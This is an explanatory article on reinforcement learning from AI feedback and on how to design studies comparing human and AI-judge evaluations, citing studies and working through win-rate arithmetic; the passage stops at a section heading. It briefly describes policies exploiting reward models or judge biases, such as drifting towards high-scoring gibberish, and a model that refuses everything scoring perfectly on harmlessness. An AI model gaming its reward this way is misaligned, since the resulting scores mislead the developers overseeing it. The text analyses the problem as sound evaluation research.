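# Do people and automatic metrics judge models trained on AI feedback differently?

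## Training on AI feedback and the two ways of judging the result

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second language model, instead of a person, to judge which answers are better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the name RLAIF in *Constitutional AI*, where they had a model label harmful answers and left the rest of the RLHF procedure unchanged. RLAIF spread largely because AI labels are cheaper. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a human preference label costs about a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent.

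Anyone who trains a model this way then has to check whether it improved. Either people or a program can judge its answers, and the program is now usually another language model. It is an open question whether the two kinds of judgment differ for models trained on AI feedback.

### One prompt through the training procedure

Training on AI feedback starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers make this model by taking one that has learnt to predict text and fine-tuning it on example answers. They later use it as the baseline for measuring any gain.

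In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained models at Google to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer worries that a girlfriend in another country, whom they met online, might meet someone else when she starts college. A language model picks each next word at random, weighted by its predicted probabilities, so it can produce many summaries of the same post. One summary describes an amazing relationship and an insecurity "due to lack of college graduation". Another describes the fear plainly and ends by asking whether it is ridiculous.

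A labeller now picks the better summary. The labeller is a person in RLHF and a language model in RLAIF. The model's prompt contains the post, both summaries, a definition of a good summary (coherence, accuracy, coverage, overall quality) and a request to explain the choice. Here the model chose the second summary. Lee and colleagues point out that its explanation wrongly says the first summary describes the girlfriend as having already graduated. The choice may still be right, and training uses only the choice, not the explanation.

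The label can express a degree of preference. Lee and colleagues take the probabilities that the labelling model gives to "1" and "2" as its next word, repeat the query with the summaries in the opposite order, and average the two results for each summary. The label might then be 0.4 for the first summary and 0.6 for the second.

Many thousands of such picks go into training a reward model. This is a language model adapted to take a prompt and one answer and return a single number. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

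$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred summary one point above the other. Then $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the loss is about 1.31, and training adjusts the model to bring it down. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. It means something next to the reward of another answer to the same prompt.

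In the last stage the developers make a copy of the baseline model and train it further. This copy is the policy. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the summary, and the training algorithm makes the word choices behind high-scoring summaries more probable. Lee and colleagues maximise

$$(1-\beta)\times \text{reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance from the baseline model},$$

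with $\beta$ set to 0.05. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's word probabilities have moved from those of the baseline model. Without such a penalty the policy can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly; Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, speak of "incoherent gibberish".

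Summaries of another Reddit post show how the models' outputs differ. The writer bought a used computer for 5000kr and a monitor for about 2000kr, and an angry mother wants the computer returned. The baseline model's summary gives the purchase and the quarrel in a single sentence. The RLAIF policy's summary adds that some of the money came from a card the family shares and that the mother fears being cheated. It also wrongly gives the computer's price as 7000kr, a sum that includes the monitor. The RLHF policy's summary gets both prices right but leaves out the card. Lee and colleagues present both the RLAIF and RLHF summaries as better than the baseline's. It is much less obvious which of the two is better, and a quick reader, a careful reader and an AI judge could well disagree.

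### Other routes from AI feedback to a trained model

The reward model is optional. In direct RLAIF, a variant named by Lee and colleagues, a language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rescaled rating is used as the reward. This avoids a known weakness of reward models, which are trained on the baseline model's answers and become less reliable as the policy's answers diverge from those.

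Direct preference training drops the reinforcement learning as well. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took 64,000 prompts, each with four answers scored by OpenAI's GPT-4. They paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the baseline model. RLAIF in the broad sense still includes this method, because it trains on a model's preferences.

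Written principles can guide how an AI labels responses. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. A typical one begins, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" People supplied about 135,000 labels for helpfulness and the AI supplied about 183,000 for harmlessness, so the first RLAIF model was trained on both human and AI feedback.

The most important variant in 2026 is the rubric reward. A program can check a mathematical answer against a known solution and check code by running it. Medical advice has no such check, so developers write a list of criteria for each prompt and have an AI judge decide whether the answer meets each one. The reward is the share of criteria met, usually weighted by importance. In an example Lambert prints, the prompt asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The criteria include that the answer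 list exactly five artefacts, that each come from a different culture and period, and that the language stimulate curiosity. The judge can check the first by counting, but the third depends on its taste. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write that training on rubrics "has become a standard way" to handle tasks without checkable answers. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

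### Human verdicts and automatic ones

People most often judge models by stating a preference. Lee and colleagues showed raters a post with summaries from several models and had them rank the summaries from best to worst, without ties. Three raters ranked each set. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type their own prompt and vote between two anonymous models.

Researchers often summarize preferences as a win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's answer is preferred to another's. If raters choose model A's answer over model B's on 63 prompts out of 100, A has a win rate of 63% against B, and 50% would be a draw. A win rate measures how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model with slightly better answers on most prompts can beat one with far better answers on a few. To compare many models, researchers often convert the preferences into Elo scores, which were developed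 for chess. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. Bai and colleagues calculated Elo scores for 24 model versions from about 18,000 comparisons by crowdworkers.

Ratings judge each answer by itself. Lee and colleagues switched from rankings to ratings for harmlessness because so many pairs of answers were equally safe that ranking them made little sense. Raters instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke a model into saying something harmful and then rate their own success from 0 to 4. They also trained a language model to predict that rating and used its predictions as a further measure of harmfulness. These predicted scores are based on human judgements, but no person has read the particular answers being scored.

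In a third form of human judgement, someone uses the output to do a task and the researcher records whether they succeed. If one group of readers saw the RLAIF summary of the computer post and another saw the RLHF summary, and both were asked what the computer cost, the first group would say 7000kr and the second 5000kr. The first group might still have preferred its summary for the extra detail if it had seen both. Preference studies are far cheaper to run than task studies, but they can miss this kind of error.

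The main automatic metric is the AI judge, a language model that a researcher prompts to score an answer or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which established the practice, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That figure measures agreement over a mixed set of answers from 2023 chatbots, and it may not hold for answers from a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts.

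An AI judge can produce a win rate, as people can, or an average score, and the two measures can rank models differently even when the judge is the same. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, Tunstall and colleagues reported 7.34 for their model Zephyr and 6.86 for Meta's much larger Llama 2 Chat. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with that of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2 Chat had the higher win rate, 92.7% against 90.6% for Zephyr, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

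Reward models can also serve as metrics. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, distinguishes pairwise AI judges, which are given both answers together, from reward models, which score each answer separately. Rubric scores can likewise be used in both training and evaluation. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and an AI judge checks whether each answer meets them.

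The oldest automatic metrics need no language model. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. A good summary in different words scores poorly, and a summary that gives the wrong price scores almost as high as it would with the right one. Researchers once used such metrics as training rewards, and Lee and colleagues note that the results did not fully match human notions of quality. The concern that training on an automatic score may raise the score more than it improves the text for readers therefore predates RLAIF.

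### One kind of model for the reward and the evaluation

ROUGE was plainly a crude metric, but an AI judge reads the whole answer, can give reasons, and often agrees with people, which makes it tempting to use the same judge for both training and evaluation. Lambert describes how prompting a language model to judge first supplied cheap preference labels, then evaluation at scale, and more recently rubric rewards. *Judging the Judges* (2026) calls this technique the dominant way of evaluating models and observes that work on rubric training treats the training judge, the AI judge whose verdicts supply the reward, as a fixed implementation detail. In its own experiments, changing the judge while keeping the rubric constant produced a meaningfully different policy, which suggests that the choice of judge matters.

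*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that gave rubric rewards their name, used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini both to judge a small open model's answers during training and to score the trained model on HealthBench. The best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings. The result has some support beyond gpt-4o-mini's judgment, because the HealthBench criteria came from physicians and a parallel experiment in science found a smaller gain, of up to 7%, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. But none of the evaluations the paper describes had a doctor read the trained models' answers. Its test of whether the judge agreed with people instead compared practitioner-approved answers with deliberately altered versions. The 31% gain therefore reflects gpt-4o-mini's scoring, and it is unknown how much of it a patient or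 physician would notice.

AI judges can still influence human evaluation by helping to select the outputs that people see. Before raters saw any summaries, Lee and colleagues chose which of four saved versions of each policy to evaluate, based partly on its win rate over the baseline as judged by a language model and partly on a dozen examples they checked by hand.

Training requires a verdict on every answer at every step, so the judge's price matters. Yang and colleagues put the price of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times that of gpt-4o-mini. They trained with gpt-4o-mini and used Claude only for periodic checks. A judge used for such checks that comes from a different model family and has no part in the reward is called a held-out judge.

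Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. If the training judge overrates long, orderly answers, for example, the policy will learn to write them, and the same judge will then score the change as an improvement. A held-out judge helps to the extent that its biases differ from the training judge's. Only people reading the same answers can establish whether they differ enough.

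## The comparison that would answer the question

Suppose a developer trains a model on AI feedback and makes three claims: people prefer it to the baseline model, people like it as much as a model trained on human feedback, and an AI judge rates it higher than people do. A study can settle one of these claims without settling the others.

### Three questions

Human raters can read pairs of answers and judge whether a model trained on AI feedback is better than its baseline. They can also compare it with a model trained on human feedback, so that a developer can learn whether cheap AI labels can replace expensive human ones. Neither comparison involves an automatic metric, so neither can show that people and metrics judge differently.

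To answer the question, a study has to test whether the human-metric gap is larger after AI feedback than after human feedback. A model's gap is its win rate according to an automatic metric minus its win rate according to human raters, on the same answers. Measuring the gap only for the AI-feedback model proves little, because an AI judge may disagree with people about every model. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will overrate any model that became wordier in training, whether the labels came from people or an AI.

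Suppose people prefer both trained models to the baseline on 60% of prompts and split evenly when they compare the two directly. If an AI judge preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline on 75% of prompts and the human-feedback model on 65%, that would suggest that training on AI feedback had widened the gap between the judge's ratings and people's. If the judge's figure were 70% for both models, it would exceed people's by the same amount for each, and the source of the labels would not explain the gap. Lee and colleagues had people compare their models with the baseline and with each other, but they do not report how an AI judge scored the summaries those people ranked, so their results don't show how large the gap is for either model.

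Researchers more often publish a judge's rate of agreement with people, which only limits how large the gap can be. If the judge and the raters disagree on a share $d$ of prompts, the gap can lie anywhere between $-d$ and $+d$. At 80% agreement, the gap is zero if the disagreements favour each model equally and 20 points if they all favour one model. Correlations can also mislead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge with an overall correlation of 0.47, which many teams would accept. When that judge was used to choose among several answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have brought.

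### The gap and the difference between two gaps

Let $W_{\text{judge}}(M)$ be the share of prompts on which an AI judge prefers model $M$'s answer to the baseline's, and $W_{\text{people}}(M)$ the share on which people do. The gap for one model is

$$G(M) = W_{\text{judge}}(M) - W_{\text{people}}(M).$$

Write AI for the model trained on AI feedback and HF for the one trained on human feedback. The quantity of interest is

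$$D = G(\text{AI}) - G(\text{HF}).$$

In the first imagined case above, the gaps are 15 and 5 points and $D$ is 10 points. Rearranging the terms gives another way to read it:

$$D = \big[W_{\text{judge}}(\text{AI}) - W_{\text{judge}}(\text{HF})\big] - \big[W_{\text{people}}(\text{AI}) - W_{\text{people}}(\text{HF})\big].$$

$D$ is the lead the judge gives the AI-feedback model over the human-feedback model, minus the lead people give it. A positive $D$ means a developer who relied on the judge would overestimate what AI feedback achieves relative to human feedback.

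The subtraction only works if the judge and the people assess the same models. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit that uses language models to simulate human raters, lists a simulated and a human win rate for most of the training methods it tested. For PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the simulated win rate is 46.8% and the human one is 55.1%. But the simulated raters judged a model trained on simulated feedback, while the people judged a different model, trained on human feedback. The difference of about minus 8 points could therefore come from the training labels or the raters, so it can't be used to measure the gap. The design suited the paper's purpose, which was to check that a cheap simulation ranks training methods in the same order as the full human procedure.

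Both trained models also need the same opponent. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 opponents on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares every model with a single fixed one. They found that the choice of opponent affected how closely automatic rankings matched human ones about as much as the choice of judge did. Part of the reason is that every model has a win rate near 100% against an opponent that nearly always loses, which leaves little room for people and judges to differ. The baseline is the natural opponent because both models started from it, but if both beat it on nine prompts out of ten, a stronger opponent would be more informative.

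### Random error makes a gap by itself

People and judges can report different win rates even if they have exactly the same standards and differ only in how often they slip. Suppose a model is truly better than the baseline on a share $p$ of prompts, and a rater picks the wrong answer with probability $e$, whichever model wrote it. The model then wins in two ways. On a share $p(1-e)$ of prompts it is better and the rater notices. On a share $(1-p)e$ it is worse and the rater makes a mistake. The observed win rate is the sum,

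$$W = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + p(1-2e).$$

Take $p = 0.8$. A judge that errs on 5% of prompts reports $0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 77\%$. People who err on 25% report $0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 65\%$. That is a gap of 12 points, though neither side has any bias for or against the model. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of this spurious gap in general:

$$G = (e_{\text{people}} - e_{\text{judge}})(2p - 1).$$

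Here the gap is $0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. It grows with the difference in error rates and with how much better the trained model really is. The gap is zero when the two models are equally good and negative when the trained model is worse.

Subtracting the human-feedback model's gap from the AI-feedback model's gap removes this effect only when both models beat the baseline equally often. Suppose the human-feedback model is truly better than the baseline on 60% of prompts instead of 80%, and nothing else changes.

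| Model | Truly better than baseline | Judge reports ($e = 0.05$) | People report ($e = 0.25$) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 80% | 77% | 65% | 12 points |
| Human feedback | 60% | 59% | 55% | 4 points |

The gaps differ by 8 points, and all of that difference comes from random error. It equals $2(e_{\text{people}} - e_{\text{judge}})(p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{HF}})$. If the AI-feedback model is the weaker one, the same kind of error could make its gap smaller than the other model's, so that it appears to pass the test.

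Error rates as far apart as 5% and 25% are plausible. Dubois and colleagues found that a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others on 66% of pairs. If every pair has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently, that corresponds to an error rate of about 26%. GPT-4 with a fixed prompt departed from the majority of its own repeated verdicts only 10% of the time, which by the same arithmetic is an error rate of about 8%. On the Reddit summaries that Lee and colleagues used, human raters agreed with one another on 73–77% of pairs, so their error rate would be 13–16%. If the human error rate is 15%, the gap in the example shrinks from 12 points to 6. These conversions are rough, because people sometimes disagree out of taste rather than error, and GPT-4 may agree with itself while repeating a mistake.

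The number of raters per pair matters for the same reason. If three raters are each wrong 25% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time, and they would report 71% where a single rater would report 65%. Two studies of identical models could publish gaps of 6 and 12 points because one of them used a majority vote.

Subtracting one half from both sides of the win-rate formula gives a form that a study can test:

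$$W - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Random error pulls every win rate towards 50% by a constant factor. If nothing else separates people from a judge, people's distance from 50% should be the same fraction of the judge's distance for every model. The *AlpacaFarm* results allow a check on four models that Dubois and colleagues had not trained, where only the raters differ. GPT-4's win rate was 79.0% with the simulated raters and 69.8% with people, so people's distance from 50% was 0.68 of the simulated raters' distance. For an older OpenAI model, Davinci001, the win rates were 24.4% and 32.5%, which also gives 0.68. Random error could explain both results. But for ChatGPT the win rates were 61.4% and 52.9%, a fraction of only 0.25, and for Meta's LLaMA 7B they were 11.3% and 6.5%, so people were further from 50% than the simulated raters. Those two models need some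 other explanation. Dubois and colleagues left the deliberately added noise out of their evaluation because uniform noise does not change rankings. The formula confirms this, but uniform noise does change the distances between models, and therefore the size of any gap.

A correction exists for the case where a judge errs at different rates in the two directions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, who are a different group from the one at Google, write $q_1$ for the probability that the judge recognises a correct answer and $q_0$ for the probability that it recognises an incorrect one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the same relation holds for win rates. There $q_1$ becomes the probability of picking the trained model when it is the better one, and $q_0$ the probability of picking the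 baseline when the baseline is better. The expected win rate is $(q_0 + q_1 - 1)p + (1 - q_0)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{W + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $q_0 = q_1 = 0.95$, the correction turns the judge's 77% into the true 80%. The values of $q_0$ and $q_1$ come from a sample that people have also labelled, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat those human labels as the truth. That is reasonable for estimating human opinion cheaply, but it can't measure the gap between people and the judge, because converting the judge's verdicts into predicted human verdicts removes that gap. A study of the gap has to estimate the noise on each side separately, by having several people read the same pair and running the judge on it more than once.

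### Why a reversal is stronger evidence

Raters can also compare the two trained models directly. Let $p$ now be the share of prompts on which the AI-feedback model is truly better than the human-feedback model. Random error still pulls the result towards 50%, but it cannot move it to the other side of 50% as long as $e$ is below one half. If the AI-feedback model is truly better on 40% of prompts, people with an error rate of 25% will report 45% and a judge with an error rate of 5% will report 41%. Random error alone could therefore explain a study that finds 45% from people and 41% from the judge. If people report 45% and the judge 58%, on enough prompts to rule out chance, the difference must have another cause.

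The argument assumes that errors don't depend on which model is better, but they may. A judge could recognise the AI-feedback model's better answers 95% of the time and the human-feedback model's only 80% of the time. If the AI-feedback model's answer were truly better in 45% of comparisons, the judge would prefer it in $0.95 \times 0.45 + 0.20 \times 0.55$, or about 54%. The study is trying to detect errors that favour one model, so this reversal would be a real finding. It would not show whether the judge or the human raters were biased, since hurried raters might favour one model's style just as easily.

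People and an automatic judge can also disagree because some differences are harder to see than others. Suppose the AI-feedback model is better on 60% of prompts, but in small ways, such as a slightly more accurate price, that lead people to choose the worse answer 45% of the time. On the other 40%, the human-feedback model is better in obvious ways, and people choose wrongly only 5% of the time. People would then prefer the AI-feedback model on $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 35\%$ of prompts, while a careful judge with a 5% error rate throughout would prefer it on 59%. They would disagree about which model is better even though neither is biased towards a model and both apply the same standards. A second round of human ratings, with more time or expert raters, would distinguish this case from a real difference in standards. If people had only missed details, their ratings should move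 towards the judge's as they notice more.

Fiedler reports a case in which uneven judge errors reversed a result. Two judges marked answers by Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points lower and the second judge put it 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the scores with a single pair of error rates for both models increased the error, and the corrected estimate from Mistral Large put Gemma 33 points below Qwen. Correcting for judge error when comparing two policies therefore requires human labels on both policies' answers.

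A reversal is also weaker evidence when the models are nearly tied. In mathematics, where Fiedler's two models were within half a point of each other, both judges gave Qwen a lead of about 4 points. Dubois and colleagues report a reversal between two nearly tied models. People gave a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples a higher win rate than one fine-tuned on 52,000 (44.3% to 40.7%), while simulated raters favoured the model fine-tuned on 52,000 (39.2% to 36.7%). Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so neither lead is clearly more than chance.

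### Four models to train

A comparison of gaps needs a baseline and two policies, and a fourth model makes the result much easier to interpret.

| Model | What it learns from | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Example answers only | Common opponent and starting point |
| AI feedback | An AI's verdicts on pairs of answers | The model in question |
| Human feedback | People's verdicts on the same pairs | Shows the gap that any feedback training produces |
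| Imitation | Answers written by the labelling model | Shows the gap that comes from resembling the labelling model |

Developers make the imitation model without verdicts, by giving the training prompts to the language model that would otherwise have supplied the labels and fine-tuning the baseline on its answers. Suppose the AI-feedback model has a gap of 12 points and the human-feedback model has a gap of 4. If the imitation model also has a gap of 12, a judge related to the labelling model may simply give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and training on verdicts would have added nothing to the gap. If the imitation model's gap is 4, the verdicts are the more likely cause of the AI-feedback model's larger gap.

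Including the imitation model also helps avoid crediting AI feedback for an improvement that has another cause. An AI-feedback model often learns from two systems, a teacher that wrote the example answers for the baseline and a labeller that labelled the pairs. When the labeller is much stronger than the teacher, the trained model may improve simply because it learned from a stronger system, and plain imitation might have worked as well.

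Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this on the models of the time in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. They then trained three versions of each of several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. The first version was trained to imitate the GPT-3.5 answers to all the prompts. The second was trained to imitate GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and received AI feedback on the other 90%. For the feedback, GPT-4 chose between a GPT-3.5 answer and the model's own answer, and the model was then trained directly on those preferences. The third version was trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

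GPT-4 then compared each version's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with an older OpenAI model's answers. AI feedback beat imitation of GPT-3.5 for every starting model, sometimes by more than 10 points, though the gain was modest for the smallest Llama. But imitation of GPT-4 matched or beat AI feedback for every starting model, so the first comparison alone was not enough to credit the gain to AI feedback. When Sharma and colleagues also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the teacher in the feedback version, the feedback added little or nothing to imitation alone. Repeating the experiment with Anthropic's Claude as teacher, labeller and judge gave the same pattern.

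Their explanation is that preference training can only choose among answers that someone has produced. They illustrate it with a simulation of 100 possible answers in which a weak student mostly gives answers around the 40th percentile of quality and a strong teacher gives answers around the 80th. Labels on pairs of the student's answers improve the student, but hardly any of those pairs contain an answer as good as the teacher's usual one, so copying the teacher improves the student more. The simulation also suggests that feedback should work better than copying when the student already produces some answers better than the teacher's.

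The result is strong evidence about what to credit for a gain, but it doesn't show whether people and automatic metrics judge the models differently, because no person read the answers. The judge was always the model that had supplied the labels, with the same prompt. Sharma and colleagues chose this setup to give AI feedback its best chance, which makes its failure to beat imitation more striking. But GPT-4 might favour a model that has learnt to write like GPT-4, and only human raters could show how much that raised the imitation model's score. Sharma and colleagues also tried three learning rates for imitation and kept the best checkpoint, but used a single fixed rate for the preference training. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Lambert still describes the conditions under which AI labels do better than human labels as not fully established.

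### What to hold constant

The two policies should differ as little as possible except in who supplied the labels. They should share the same starting model, the same prompts and, where a reward model or direct preference training uses pairs, the same pairs of answers. Lee and colleagues came close to this by having a language model relabel existing sets of human-labelled pairs. However, identical settings can favour one kind of label. For summaries, they started the two reward models from different checkpoints because each kind of label worked slightly better with a different one. The choice of checkpoint changed accuracy by about one point or less in each case, which is small enough to ignore. A study with a larger effect should run both settings for both kinds of label.

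To measure the gap between human and automatic judgments, it is better to compare policies trained on equal numbers of human and AI labels than on equal budgets. At the prices Lambert gives, a dollar buys one human label or more than a hundred AI labels, and a policy trained on a hundred times more labels would differ in much more than the labeller. A developer choosing between the two kinds of label will still want to know what the same budget achieves with each.

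Even when the numbers of AI and human labels are equal, the AI labels are more consistent. Dubois and colleagues trained one model on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and another on labels from a pool of 13 simulated raters, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random to mimic human inconsistency. Human raters preferred the first model to a reference model on 50% of prompts, and the second on 43%. Both models were trained on AI feedback, so the difference had nothing to do with people's values. A study that compares training on clean AI labels with training on noisy human ones will mix this effect with the one it is meant to measure. One remedy is to train an additional model on AI labels after flipping enough of them to make them about as inconsistent as the human ones.

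Both policies should also be trained with the same optimisation method and an equal search for good settings. A researcher who trains one by reinforcement learning and the other by direct preference training cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the labels.

Drift from the baseline is the hardest thing to equalise. The penalty weight $\beta$ discourages drift but does not determine how much occurs, so two policies with the same $\beta$ can end up at different distances from the baseline. In the *AlpacaFarm* experiments with human labels, win rates rose as training pushed the reward up, then fell while the reward was still rising. With consistent GPT-4 labels, the fall did not appear. A comparison after a fixed number of training steps might therefore measure one policy while its win rate is rising and the other while its win rate is falling. It is safer to save checkpoints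 of both policies at several distances, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and plot the gap between people's and the judge's win rates against distance to see how quickly it grows for each kind of label. At zero distance the policy is the baseline, so people and the judge should both report 50% and the gap is zero.

### Several runs and several checkpoints

Training involves chance, both in the order of the examples and in the answers the policy samples. A number called the random seed controls this chance, so the same recipe with a different seed gives a different model. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives, with three seeds each, on a measure of how far a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. One objective gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the other gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. A researcher who ran each once could have concluded that either was better. In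 *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between repeated runs of one recipe was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. Using more test prompts reduces the sampling error but not the variation between runs.

How much results vary between seeds depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures on three models and found that direct preference training was generally less sensitive to the seed. Across all the procedures, the standard deviation of the paper's main score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Developers also can't rely on training curves to spot an unlucky run. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that seeds with nearly identical training rewards had divergent test results, with one run earning little more than credit for correct formatting.

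If training uses a reward model, each repeat of the experiment should retrain that model too. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that did about equally well on familiar data. Pairs from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Policies trained against two such models will learn different habits, some of which an AI judge may rate higher than a human reader would.

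These figures concern accuracy, rewards and similar scores. The gap may vary less between runs, because a run that happens to turn out well should score higher with both people and the judge. Researchers can only find out by measuring the gap on several runs of each kind, and they should include the variation between runs, as well as between prompts, when they calculate the uncertainty of $D$.

Each run also produces many checkpoints, and researchers have to choose which ones people will read. Choosing with an AI judge, as Lee and colleagues partly did, can bias the result in two ways. The first comes from reusing prompts. The checkpoint that scores best on a set of prompts usually does so partly by luck, so its score on those prompts overstates its quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in systems that repeatedly generate candidates and keep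 the best. After 19 rounds, the gain on the items used for selection exceeded the gain on fresh items by 10.8 points with 16 selection items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256. If a study reports the judge's win rate on the selection prompts but has people read answers to fresh ones, only the judge's win rate is inflated, which biases the gap between the two.

New prompts fix that problem but not the other one, which is that selection by the judge favours checkpoints the judge overrates. Suppose people prefer one checkpoint to the baseline on 62% of prompts and another on 64%, while the judge prefers them on 74% and 68%. The judge selects the first, which it overrates by 12 points, over the second, which it overrates by 4. It would do the same on any number of new prompts, because its preference does not depend on the particular prompts used. Using the same procedure for both policies does not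 cancel the effect, since it will be stronger for the policy whose checkpoints vary more in how much the judge overrates them.

The simplest protection is to choose the checkpoints before anyone sees a score, for example at set distances from the baseline, and have both people and the automatic judge rate all of them. If the budget allows only one checkpoint per run, people can choose it using a separate set of prompts. That would bias the choice towards checkpoints that people like and could make the gap look too small, so fixing the distance in advance is still better.

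## Human comparisons of AI-feedback and human-feedback training

Only a few studies have trained one model on AI feedback and another on human feedback and then had people compare the two. Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test, circulating the results in 2023 and publishing them in 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, but reviews still rely on the study. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites it as showing that AI feedback performs about as well as human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AI feedback more cautiously as "competitive in some settings".

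### Summaries and dialogue at Google

Lee and colleagues started every policy from the smallest version of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model family. For summaries, they used 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries that people had already compared. For helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they used pairs of assistant answers that Anthropic had published with human labels, more than 40,000 pairs for each task. The largest version of PaLM 2 then labelled the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and ran the same reinforcement learning against each.

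The human evaluation had about 2,000 rating instances. Three raters judged each instance, which was one post or conversation with answers from several models. The instances cover all three tasks and several side experiments, so each win rate is based on only some of them, and small differences could go undetected.

Agreement among the raters, measured by Kendall's W, ranged from 0.6 to 0.7 across the rating sessions. W is 1 when all raters give the same ranking, and it averages 0.33 when three raters rank at random. The agreement is therefore weaker than the figures suggest, equivalent to an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.55 between two raters' rankings.

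| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

People preferred both trained models to the baseline by similar margins. When they compared the two trained models directly, each won about half the time, and neither unadjusted result differed significantly from 50%. Raters ranked all the answers to a prompt together, and every win rate comes from those rankings, so the three rows are not independent evidence.

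An even split can mean that people find two different answers equally good, or that the answers are so alike that the choice is close to random. Raters had to rank without ties, so the win rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Lee and colleagues note that the two policies often wrote similar summaries. Where they differed, the human-feedback policy sometimes invented details, such as stating that a writer was 20 years old when the post gave no age. The AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked anything like that. Annotators ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote them. The scores did not differ significantly, but a sample of 70 would reveal only a large difference.

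Harmless dialogue was the only task with a clear winner. Raters marked 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers as harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline, and its lead over both was statistically significant. But raters judged only harmlessness, so a model that declined every request would have scored 100%, and the paper gives no helpfulness ratings for these policies. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Li and colleagues found in 2024 that basic AI feedback made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct.

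### Adjusting the win rates for length

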